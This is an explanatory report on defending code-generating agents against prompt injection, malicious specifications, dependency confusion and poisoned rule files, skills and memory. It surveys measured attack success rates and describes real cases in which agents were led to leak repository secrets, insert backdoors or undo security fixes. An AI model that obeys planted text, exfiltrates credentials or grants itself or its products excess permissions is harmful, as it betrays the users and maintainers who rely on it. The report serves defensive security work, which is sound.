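# Securing a code-generating agent against prompt injection, malicious specifications, dependency confusion and poisoned templates or memories

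## What a code-generating agent reads and produces, and who can tamper with it

A code-generating agent is an AI system that takes a written request, reads a software project's files, and writes, and often runs, the requested software. Examples include Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot. Each pairs a language model with a surrounding program called the harness. The model proposes an action, such as reading a file or running a command, and the harness performs it and adds the result to the text the model continues from. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used coding agents daily at work.

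Some code-generating agents also build other agents, with their own instructions, tools and permissions. Much of the text a code-generating agent works from comes from people other than the user who made the request. Anyone who can influence that text has some chance of influencing the resulting software, which may keep running long after the request was made.

### From ticket to deployment

In an invented example, an online retailer wants an agent that reports refund status. Every few minutes, the agent should look up refunds whose status has changed and send a short notice about each one to a message queue, which holds the notices until the retailer's customer-service software collects them. The agent needs only permission to read one database table, permission to send to one queue, and a connection to the language model that words the notices. It has no reason to change a refund, see a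 card number or browse the web.

A product manager writes this up as a ticket, which serves as the specification, and a developer hands the ticket to the company's code-generating agent. The agent reads the ticket and the project's existing source code, documentation and database description. It loads rule files such as AGENTS.md, which hold standing instructions for any coding agent that works on the project. It may start from a template, a half-finished agent that the company reuses for every new one, and it may load a skill, an installable folder of instructions and scripts for a special task. It looks up the queue's documentation on the web. It also reads the output of every command it runs, because test results and error messages come back as text too.

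Memory carries over material from earlier work. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes two kinds of memory, files of instructions that people write and notes that the agent writes for itself from the user's corrections. Both load at the start of every conversation, and both are "context, not enforced configuration". An instruction not to write to the database therefore only makes such writes less likely. To prevent them, a team needs a setting or a hook, which is a small program that the harness runs before an action and that can block it.

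The code-generating agent produces six kinds of artefact. The code queries the table and sends the notices. The dependency list names the packages that the code needs. The container file specifies how to package the program with its operating environment. The agent instructions will guide the refund agent's language model. The permission policy sets out which tables and queues the refund agent may use, and the deployment file specifies what the company's servers should start, under which account and with which passwords.

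GitHub sells a version of this path. Its cloud agent takes a task from an issue (a ticket), creates a branch, writes code, runs tests, and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the changes into the project. The agent cannot approve or merge its own work, and GitHub requires a human to review it first. At the retailer, once someone merges the pull request, the deployment system installs the packages and starts the refund agent with whatever permissions the policy grants.

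### How text turns into an order

Prompt injection means putting text into what a model reads so that the model follows the attacker's instruction instead of the user's. In the direct form, the attacker types into the system's own input. In the indirect form, the attacker has no access to the system and writes something that it will later process. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides an instruction in their CV so that a recruiting tool that scores CVs will favour their application. The indirect form is the main worry for a code-generating agent, since its user is usually an employee but the material it reads comes from many sources.

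The refund agent will face the same problem once it is running. If the refunds table has a free-text column for return reasons, every customer can write text that the agent's model reads.

Older software had a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database can never treat the contents as a command. David C argues that language models offer no place to make that separation, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from all the text so far. Developers can mark part of the text as data and train the model to treat it that way, but the underlying technology still doesn't distinguish data from instructions.

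Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found evidence for this inside the models they studied, which identify the source of a passage more by how it sounds than by its label. David C expects that prompt injection may never be fully remedied and advises designers to focus on safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do.

The harm this does in practice is harder to establish. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), the security foundation OWASP ranked prompt injection first on its 2026 list of risks in language-model applications, for the third year running. OWASP also noted that recorded incidents alone would not have put it in the top ten. It attributes the low count to teams fighting injection hard, so that fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may well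 be right, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the threat, which is one reason to look at controlled measurements of attack success as well.

### Trust boundaries and least privilege

A trust boundary separates inputs whose authors are allowed to instruct the agent from all other inputs. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) draws one for coding agents. Its trusted inputs are the user's request, the developer's system prompt and the user's private settings. Everything from the repository or from command output is untrusted, including documentation, source comments, skill files and AGENTS.md.

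AGENTS.md is hard to classify because the harness loads it for the model to follow, but any contributor to the repository can modify it. Treating it as untrusted seems correct, though well-run projects then depend every day on instructions from an untrusted source. A trusted developer's request can also bring in untrusted text. The request may amount to "build what the ticket describes", and the ticket may contain a customer's complaint that a support clerk pasted in.

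When the boundary fails, the agent becomes a confused deputy, a program that uses its broad rights on behalf of someone with fewer. Bouras and colleagues point out that a coding agent's harness has the user's privileges, while the model chooses which files and commands to use them on. David C repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Taken literally, this would mean that a builder that had read one public web page could no longer write to the retailer's repository. Teams would have to split the work between agents with different rights or accept a weaker rule.

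The broader principle is least privilege. *SkillScope* (2026) quotes the classic definition by Saltzer and Schroeder, under which a program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that for agents the principle has to apply at several levels:

- which tools the agent can see;
- whether the current step needs the tool it has picked;
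- the arguments, such as the particular table or recipient;
- how much data comes back to the model;
- what a sub-agent inherits.

A policy that gives the refund agent only one database tool may look strict at the first level but still fail at the third if the tool accepts any table.

A code-generating agent may imitate the configuration it finds in a project, and existing configurations often grant more privilege than needed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated build and release scripts) in which 99.8% had more privilege than they needed. Neither figure measures code-generating agents themselves.

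### Names, registries and hashes

Dependencies bring in code that nobody at the retailer wrote. A package manager downloads packages by name from a package registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Companies often run private registries as well. On a public registry, an outsider can register an unused name, such as one that a model has made up or one that the company already uses for a private package. In the second case, the package manager may install the outsider's package instead of the private one, which is called dependency confusion.

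A name therefore does not identify a package precisely. A cryptographic hash does so much more precisely, because it is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and changing a single byte changes it. If the dependency list pins a package to one exact version and its hash, the package manager can refuse anything else. But the hash proves only that the file is the one somebody chose earlier. If that file was malicious, every later build that uses the hash gets the same malicious file.

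### When the product is another agent

An attacker who misleads an ordinary coding assistant can do whatever the assistant can during that session. GitHub destroys its cloud agent's working environment when the session ends, which removes anything hostile left there but doesn't change the pull request. If the refund agent's policy covers the whole customer database, the excess access matters from the day of deployment until somebody notices it.

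If the over-broad policy is in the retailer's template, the delivery-status agent and any later agents built from the template also inherit it, and correcting the template does not correct the copies already in service. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, describe the same persistence in skills. When a marketplace removes a malicious skill, copies remain in other repositories and on users' machines. They also find that a user's approval applies to the skill's identity, not to a version of its contents, so a skill keeps its approval even if someone alters it after installation.

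The builder also chooses its product's privileges, and confining the builder limits these less than one might expect. Bouras and colleagues' own defence, CapScope, checks every tool call against permissions that the harness fixes before the agent reads any project file, but they state that this does not make every permitted action safe. If the builder's task includes writing a permission policy, writing it is a permitted action, so the refund agent can end up with rights that the builder never held.

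Official guidance covers this case only in part. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends prohibiting agents from modifying their own privileges. It also recommends prohibiting unapproved delegation without expiry timers and a record of the chain of grants. A builder that writes a permissive policy for the refund agent does not modify its own privileges, so the first prohibition does not apply. The second applies if the company counts building an agent as delegation, as it should.

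In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access and evaluates its permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to approve payments. The damage can be hard to see afterwards because a trusted identity performed every action, so the audit logs look legitimate.

### Three kinds of attacker

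At minimum, an attacker needs to be able to post text. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) uses the term "content injector" for an attacker who can write issues, pull requests, code comments or web pages but cannot get into private repositories. *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company Orca found that hidden instructions in a GitHub issue could give an attacker control of the Copilot agent in Codespaces, GitHub's online development environment. Microsoft has since patched the flaw. To reduce this risk in its cloud agent, GitHub lets only users with write access to the repository start a task, hides other users' comments from the agent, and filters out hidden characters.

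An attacker who publishes packages or skills has more options. Li and colleagues assume an adversary who can publish skills under any identity, change them after people have installed them, register package names on PyPI and npm, and take over a legitimate author's account. A malicious package contains code that will run, so the attack does not depend on influencing a model. The publisher still needs someone, possibly the code-generating agent itself, to choose the package or skill. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of "squatting", in which attackers publish malicious tools or agents under legitimate or similar names.

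The third attacker is allowed to write specifications. This may be a dishonest employee or contractor, or an outsider who has taken over an employee's account. Much of the technical work leaves this person out. Bouras and colleagues treat the user's request as trusted, and the most capable attacker in Maloyan and Namiot's ranking can intercept network traffic. The agencies' guidance does include an insider, who asks an update agent to install a security patch and, in the same request, to clear the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group.

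At the retailer, the equivalent is a product manager who adds a requirement that the refund agent also read the payments table, "for reconciliation". A filter for hidden instructions would not catch this, because the requirement is in plain view and comes from someone authorized to set it. The relevant control is separation of duties, which long predates AI. GitHub applies it by not letting users approve pull requests that they asked its agent to create.

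All three attackers can reach some of the same files. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) lists the ways an attacker might plant a project memory file (here called a rule file): an untrusted repository, a template, a pull request, an insider, a compromised account or a compromised dependency. An investigator who finds a hostile rule file therefore learns little about who put it there.

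### Ordinary model error

An agent can produce bad output without an attacker. Sun and colleagues gave coding agents identical tasks in projects that differed only in the security of related existing code. In the first experiment, the agents filled in missing functions in five real C and C++ projects, at places that had once contained a memory-safety flaw. The share of secure implementations was on average 35.4% lower when similar code elsewhere in the project was insecure. In the second, 96 tasks called for a new web application alongside unrelated ones. Insecure existing applications lowered the share by only 3.4% on average, compared with having no existing applications. The first experiment was more realistic but used only 20 pairs of tasks.

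When asked to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. Warning them beforehand to be careful about security reduced the copying but did not stop it. Sun and colleagues did not study deliberate planting, but they note that it would exploit the same mechanism.

An insecure function in the refund agent might therefore come from an attack or from a habit the builder picked up from nearby code, and the function alone may not show which. The difference matters for choosing defences, because this month's measured error rate is a fair guide to next month's if the model and project stay the same, whereas an attacker who fails this month can try something else. The difference matters less during review. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) recommends treating all agent-generated software as potentially compromised until independent evidence establishes otherwise,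 and adds that a reviewer who relies on the same material as the agent may inherit its blind spots. On that view, the retailer should compare the refund agent's policy with the job the agent has to do, and give little weight to the builder's explanation.

### Inputs, threats and controls

OWASP (2025) has standard names for several of these threats, including agent goal hijack, identity and privilege abuse, and agentic supply chain vulnerabilities, which are among its ten risks for agentic applications. There is no comparable list for signs of failure. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. A refused call means the last control worked but something hostile or mistaken got past an earlier one.

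| Input | Threat | Main control | Sign that the control has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification or ticket | An outsider's text acts as an order, or an entitled author asks for access the job does not need | A fixed list of who may give orders; approval by a second person | The product has a function or permission that no approved requirement explains |
| Source code and documentation | Indirect prompt injection; imitation of insecure code | Permissions fixed before the agent reads the project; independent security tests | Changes to files that the task did not concern; an old flaw reappears in new code |
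| Rule files | Hostile standing instructions affect every session | Human review of each change to the file | The agent follows a convention that nobody on the team remembers adopting |
| Templates | One flaw reaches every product built from the template | An approved version, pinned by hash | Unrelated generated agents share the same defect |
| Skills | Hostile instructions or scripts; changes after approval | Approval of one exact version, with limited tools | The installed contents differ from the approved contents |
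| Memory | False content from one task steers later ones | Limits on what may enter memory, with a source for each entry | Odd behaviour stops when the team clears the memory |
| Web pages and command output | Indirect prompt injection | Restricted network access and a check on every tool call | The agent contacts an unfamiliar host or attempts an action unrelated to the task |
| Packages | An attacker's package takes the place of the intended one | Exact versions with hashes, from an approved registry | The installed packages differ from the reviewed list |

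## Measuring how often hidden instructions succeed

AI developers and outside testers measure how often prompt injection works by staging attacks. A tester plants an instruction in something the agent will read, gives the agent an ordinary task, and checks whether it follows the planted instruction. The attack success rate is the share of these attacks that achieve their goal.

Attack success rates for the same model can vary widely between tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports test results for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. In one set of coding tests, which used a fixed list of attacks that people had written against other models, an attacker with fifteen attempts had a 0.3% chance of success. In another set, an automated attacker that had practised on the same scenarios succeeded in 57% of all attempts, but an older model answered most of the requests in place of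 Fable 5.1. To interpret such a figure, a reader has to know which attacks the testers used, how many attempts they allowed, which safeguards they switched on, and whether the attacker could adapt.

### The competition behind the benchmark

The fixed list comes from public competitions that Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs with government institutes and model developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for shares of a $40,000 prize pool. The agent worked on code in 15 of the 41 scenarios, used tools such as email or a shop's systems in 18, and operated a graphical interface through screenshots, mouse and keyboard in 8. The coding scenarios included copies of real open-source projects. The attacker could write in one place that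 an outsider might plausibly control, such as a code comment or a pull request description.

An attack succeeded only if the agent took a particular harmful action and its final message to the user gave no hint of it. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a separate judge scored the message. The harmful action was always related to the agent's real task. For example, an agent fixing a bug might insert a backdoor, which a user is less likely to notice than an email to a stranger.

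Hidden instructions succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, the success rate was 4.82% for tool use, 3.13% for computer use and 2.51% for coding. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the rate for coding may have been lowest because the scenarios resembled material from the models' safety training. If so, an agent working on an unusual project may be more vulnerable. Capability had only a slight negative correlation with attack success, which was not statistically significant, and the model's family mattered more.

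Although only 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, at least one succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Successes against each model also kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded against Opus 4.5. A benchmark built from attacks on weak models would therefore make a strong model look almost invulnerable.

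The competition's success rates seem better read as a measure of what a few hundred people managed in a few weeks than as an upper bound on what an attacker can do in a single turn. Dziemian and colleagues call them an upper bound because the rules favored attackers, who saw the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But OpenAI later rebuilt the competition's scenarios to test its automated attacker, GPT-Red, against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human participants in 13%.

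### Results for recent models

Gray Swan regularly holds new competitions and uses them to update the benchmark. The version in the Fable 5.1 card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on several models. An attacker's chance of success against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. Most of the successes were in computer use, where the rate with fifteen attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use. The overall rate with fifteen attempts was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 6.5% for Claude Fable 5.

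Other developers' models did worse in Anthropic's comparison. The best of them, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% with fifteen attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported rates of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a nearly identical list of 1,810 attacks.

These comparisons need some care, partly because of how Gray Swan selects attacks. Competitors tailor their attacks to the models in the competition, so those models tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark than other models. Anthropic therefore leaves them out of its chart. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means the chart only shows models that the attacks weren't tailored to.

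Safeguards also differed. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against prompt injection. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may add protections of their own. OpenAI's figure for Astra is for a version with safeguards on.

The 0.3% figure covers a mixture of two models. Fable 5.1 comes with classifiers, programs that look for requests touching on dangerous work in areas such as hacking. When a classifier blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 can answer it instead. This fallback happened in about half of the benchmark's coding runs. It made little difference on this benchmark, where one of 1,653 attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 and four of 5,471 succeeded against Fable 5.1.

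OpenAI also publishes results from its own tests with GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of indirect ones. Astra's failure rate on indirect attacks was lower, at 0.21%. But OpenAI used its GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so a low rate against GPT-Red is weaker evidence than the result on Gray Swan's list.

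Both companies have released newer models since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic then released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the Fable 5.1 rates are for a superseded model.

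### Attackers that adapt

A fixed list of attacks tests only whether a model resists known attacks. Anthropic warns that such lists can create "a false sense of security", and for coding it also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then runs it against the newest models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Shade is therefore well adapted to the scenarios and to earlier models, but Gray Swan does not retrain it against the model being tested.

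The card has results for an earlier version of Shade and for a stronger one, which trained for longer on more varied attacks. It also compares runs with and without probes, safeguards that inspect the results of tool calls and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Each cell below gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then how many of the 40 scenarios had at least one successful attempt. All models had extended thinking on.

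| Model | Earlier Shade, no probes | Earlier Shade, probes | Stronger Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26%; 31 | 2.05%; 18 | 56.87%; 38 | 12.80%; 36 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70%; 31 | 2.42%; 20 | 86.87%; 40 | 34.09%; 39 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68%; 27 | 0.39%; 11 | 90.93%; 40 | 18.21%; 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3%; 7 | 0.09%; 5 | 19.47%; 36 | 15.76%; 35 |

In July 2026 Willison (2026) reposted a comment by Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". That was a fair description of its results against the earlier version of Shade, but nine in ten attempts by the stronger version succeeded without probes. Opus 5 also went from looking safer than Fable 5.1 to looking less safe.

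Even a result of zero can have this problem. VentureBeat reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. Opus 4.8, a later model, accounts for all the successful attacks in the Fable 5.1 row without probes. The attackers had probably improved. The tests were different, so the results don't show that the newer model is weaker. *FrontierBreach*, from the security vendor PromptArmor, similarly presents its benchmark as the only known one with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon.

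Fallback mattered far more here than on the fixed list. Opus 4.8 supplied 95% of the valid responses to requests for Fable 5.1 with the earlier Shade, and about 64% with the stronger one. In the runs without probes, no attack succeeded on the requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself (369 with the earlier Shade and 2,826 with the stronger one). This is encouraging, but the classifier decided which requests Fable 5.1 received and may have diverted the most dangerous ones. Users receive responses from both models, not only Fable 5.1. A safeguard against misuse was sending coding work to a model that is easier to inject. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

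Probes cut the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 from 57% to 13%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36. Probes would therefore help a lot against an attacker who gets one attempt, but very little against one who gets 200. Such detectors also have their own failures, which is a reason not to rely on them alone.

### What repetition does to a small rate

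If *n* independent attempts each succeed with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At Fable 5.1's benchmark rate of 0.1%, that chance would be about 1.5% for fifteen attempts. Anthropic reports 1.0%, which suggests that the attempts were not independent.

Rounding could explain that gap, though. The raw counts are five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, and at that rate fifteen independent attempts would have a 1.05% chance of at least one success. Five successes are too few to determine whether rounding explains the gap.

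Other results show that attempts do not all have the same independent chance of success. If they did, the 0.6% success rate for one attempt against Fable 5 would grow to 8.6% over fifteen, but the reported figure is 6.5%. The earlier Shade succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1. At that rate, 200 independent attempts per scenario would almost certainly break all 40 scenarios, yet nine were never broken. VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface show the same pattern. One attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, which would imply a 98% chance of success by the twentieth, but the measured figure was only 78.6% after 200 attempts.

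The likely reason is that attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and hardly ever in others, so further attempts in a resistant scenario gain little. An average success rate may therefore be far too high or too low for a particular team. The number of scenarios in which any attack succeeded is often more useful to a team than the share of attempts that succeeded.

Small rates also add up over many readings. If a company's agents read 2,000 hostile texts, each with an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. The rate for coding alone is lower. A 0.3% chance over fifteen attempts is about 0.02% per attempt, which gives about a 33% chance of at least one success over 2,000 readings. These figures count only hostile texts, which should be a small part of what most companies' agents read.

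The 86% figure no longer holds if the readings aren't independent, because successes would cluster in companies with a weak set-up. The expected number of successes is still two per 2,000 readings, and an attacker who posts the same text in thousands of projects may not care which ones it works on.

### How a team can test its own system

Published rates do not cover a company's own files, tools and settings, so a team also needs to run its own tests. At the retailer from the previous section, the team would copy the project into an isolated environment with dummy passwords and no connection to production. It would then plant instructions that ask the agent to add a harmless marker, such as a unique word in a code comment or permission to read an empty table created only for the test. If the marker appears, the agent followed the planted instructions.

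The team should plant one instruction at a time, so that it can tell which route a successful attack used. The ticket, the source code, a rule file, a web page and command output each need a separate test, as does text that a user pastes into the request, such as a customer's complaint. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text in user messages among the things that may call for changes to prompts or the harness. The planted request should be close to the agent's real task, as in the Gray Swan competition, because an agent may find an obviously irrelevant request easier to ignore.

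Testing with harmless markers may overstate the danger, because a model may agree to add an odd comment but refuse to copy a password. The test may also understate the danger, because the team's own staff are probably much weaker attackers than Shade. The resulting rate is better for finding weak routes and comparing versions than for estimating the chance of a real breach.

The team should also run the same tasks with nothing planted. An agent that refuses every request would pass any injection test, so the team has to know whether it still completes normal work. The clean runs also provide a baseline for errors. When OpenAI simulated Astra on its employees' coding tasks, Astra in rare cases gave automations broader permissions than the task required. If the refund agent writes an overly broad policy in a test with planted text, this suggests that the injection worked only if the clean runs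 produce narrower policies.

To check the result, the team needs a log of tool calls and network requests, and a program that searches it for the forbidden action. The agent's summary is not enough, because each successful attack in the competition had to leave the summary looking innocent. The team also needs to search every finished artefact for the marker, because a log entry for writing a policy file may look normal even when the file's contents are not.

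When testing a builder of agents, the team should also test the agent it built. The team starts the refund agent in the isolated environment, plants text in the column for return reasons, and checks what the refund agent does. If the original test concerned a rule file or memory, the team should also give the builder an unrelated task in a new session, because the effect may appear only then.

The number of trials needed depends on the success rate the team wants to rule out. If hidden instructions succeeded 1% of the time, 300 independent trials would still produce no successes about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 300 trials with no successes, the team can therefore rule out a rate of 1% or more with about 95% confidence, but not a lower rate. Ruling out 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 trials with no successes.

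Repeated runs of the same hidden instruction are not independent trials. If a team tests 30 different instructions ten times each and the repeats always agree, it learns no more from the 300 runs than it would from 30 trials. If none of the 30 instructions succeeds, the true success rate could still be nearly 10%.

The team should repeat the whole set after each change of model, and ideally after changes to the harness, the safeguards or the rule files. Small differences between versions mean little. Suppose injections succeed in none of 300 trials against the old model and three of 300 against the new one. If the two models were equally robust, all three successes would still fall on the new model one time in eight by chance.

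A team should also record the settings for each test and which model answered each request. Gray Swan discovered that some Claude runs labeled "without thinking" in earlier tests had used thinking because a default in Anthropic's API had changed, and a team could easily make the same mistake. Without a record of which model answered, a change in fallback could look like a change in robustness.

### Whether the rates are low enough

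It is reasonable to argue that current models are robust enough for routine coding work. On Gray Swan's list, the fifteen-attempt success rate fell from 6.5% for Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1, and from 27.0% to 8.5% between successive OpenAI flagships. Cheaper models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 are improving too, according to *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026). Products add further defenses. In Anthropic's tests of browser use, none of 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded with auto mode on. Auto mode, now the default in Claude Code, combines probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

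Anthropic also argues that its Shade tests are much harsher than real conditions, because a real attacker usually does not know the details of the target's setup and each failed attempt raises the risk of detection. On this view, prompt injection is another ordinary software risk that a company can manage with updates and code review.

Those who want architectural limits reply that no attack success rate above zero is safe at scale. Dziemian and colleagues argue that even a low rate is a meaningful risk because agents may process thousands of outside inputs a day. They call for designs that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions. The rise in the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93% strengthens their argument, since only the attacker had changed.

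Which test results are more realistic depends largely on whether attackers can practise. Anthropic's argument works best for a private codebase like the retailer's, where an outsider cannot see the rule files or the internal tools. It is weaker for open-source projects. An attacker can copy the whole repository, pay for the same model and harness, and make hundreds of attempts on a private computer, where the maintainers will never see the failures. The text the attacker finally posts in an issue may be the version that worked. For such a project, the Shade results may be more realistic than those from the fixed list.

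The harm a successful attack can do matters as much as its probability. If the agent can only propose changes on a separate branch, and a person reviews them properly, a 1% success rate may be tolerable. The same rate is harder to accept for a builder that writes permission policies for other agents, because the effects of one successful attack can outlast the session. The published rates support using such a builder only with narrow rights and independent review of what it produces. Giving it production passwords or deploying its policies unread would mean relying on an attack success rate that the next attacker may raise.

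## Checking specifications and deciding which sources may give orders

Even the best models follow some hidden instructions, so a team also has to control what reaches the agent and whose requests it carries out. An outsider's text may get into a specification, as when a support clerk pastes a customer's complaint into one of the retailer's tickets. Someone entitled to write specifications may also ask for something harmful, like the product manager who wanted the refund agent to read the payments table.

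To deal with the complaint, the company has to know where each passage came from. No injection filter can settle whether access to the payments table is authorised, so the company needs a rule about who can approve access to payment data.

Some real cases involve both checking a specification and deciding whether its source may give orders. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes a small game bot that turned its users' feature requests into GitHub issues, which a coding agent then implemented. One user asked for a new command and, in text that GitHub does not display, also asked for a secret advantage for themselves. The feature existed to collect outsiders' suggestions, so the bot's owner could not simply block outsiders and needed to limit what a suggestion could change.

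### Comment and Control

Many projects use GitHub Actions, GitHub's workflow service, to start an AI agent whenever someone opens an issue or a pull request. In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, showed that outsiders could take over three such agents by posting text on GitHub: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent (Guan, 2026, *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*).

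The injected instructions reached Anthropic's agent through the title of a pull request, and Google's through the title and comments of an issue. Copilot read them in a hidden passage of an issue, which someone on the project first had to assign to it. Each agent published the repository's own keys or access tokens on GitHub, where the attacker could collect them.

Anthropic rated the flaw critical, blocked the command Guan had used, expanded its security documentation and paid $100. It also said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Google paid $1,337, and Guan mentions no specific fix from the company. GitHub closed the report as a known issue but reopened it after Guan objected, paid $500, and described the exposure as an architectural limitation that it was looking for ways to reduce. Guan considers blocking single commands futile, because other commands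 do the same job, and recommends giving each agent only the tools and secrets on a short approved list.

Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that none of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the public catalogue number for a known flaw. Guan told Lyons that some users were still pinned to a vulnerable version. In June, Microsoft (2026) reported that another Anthropic product, the Claude Code GitHub Action, could also expose a workflow's secrets when it read untrusted GitHub content.

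These attacks were researchers' demonstrations. To find out how often people attempt them, Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They confirmed 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. Nineteen were attempts to steal an agent's secrets, and 19 targeted repositories belonging to six large technology companies. The true number is higher, because a search for hidden text would have missed the visible titles that Guan used. By 10 November, only one of the attacked projects had deleted the text. Several had closed the issue, but agents can still read the text of a closed issue.

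### Bug reports that ask for a flaw

A program-repair agent reads a bug report and writes a patch. Anyone may report a bug in an open-source project, so an attacker can use a false report to request, in ordinary language and without hidden instructions, a change that introduces a security flaw.

Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025), in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, used a small language model to generate 51 malicious bug reports for private copies of five well-known Python projects. They gave the reports to SWE-agent, a repair agent running on Claude Sonnet 4. It wrote a patch for every report, and 46 did what the attacker wanted. Fourteen of the reports were requests to undo an earlier security fix, for instance because it supposedly broke legitimate uses, and 13 succeeded.

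Checks on the finished patches helped only somewhat. The project's tests showed no new failures for 35 of the 51. CodeQL, which scans code for known vulnerability patterns, flagged none. GitHub Copilot's review comments contained security hints for 30, but a person had to interpret them. The researchers thought a careful developer would reject most of the reports, though the requests to undo a security fix were harder to recognise.

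Writing a report cost about $0.0003, and processing one cost $0.87 on average. At those rates, a thousand reports would cost the attacker 30 cents and the project $870.

Later studies looked for patches that fix the reported bug but also add a flaw, because a project is more likely to accept such patches. In *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) tailored each bug report to the agent under attack. In the worst case, 91% of the patches that passed the tests contained the planted flaw, compared with less than 20% for earlier methods.

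In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead wrote 750 reports that an attacker could send to any agent, and tried them on GPT-5-Mini, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R. On average, 51.7% of attempts produced a patch that passed the tests and contained the flaw. Of the patches that passed, 74% to 83% contained the flaw, depending on the model. These figures probably overstate the success of a typical false report, since Trad and colleagues kept only reports that had already misled another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three models are also weaker than today's best.

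Trad and colleagues then asked other models to identify the hostile reports. Even with a list of suspicious signs, the judges were right only 62.3% of the time on average. When they could also see the patch and the results of code scanning, their accuracy rose to 65.9%, and the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.8%. In 359 of the failures, the judge mistook the planted requirement for part of a legitimate bug or feature. This mistake is understandable, because it is often impossible to tell from a request whether the project wants the feature.

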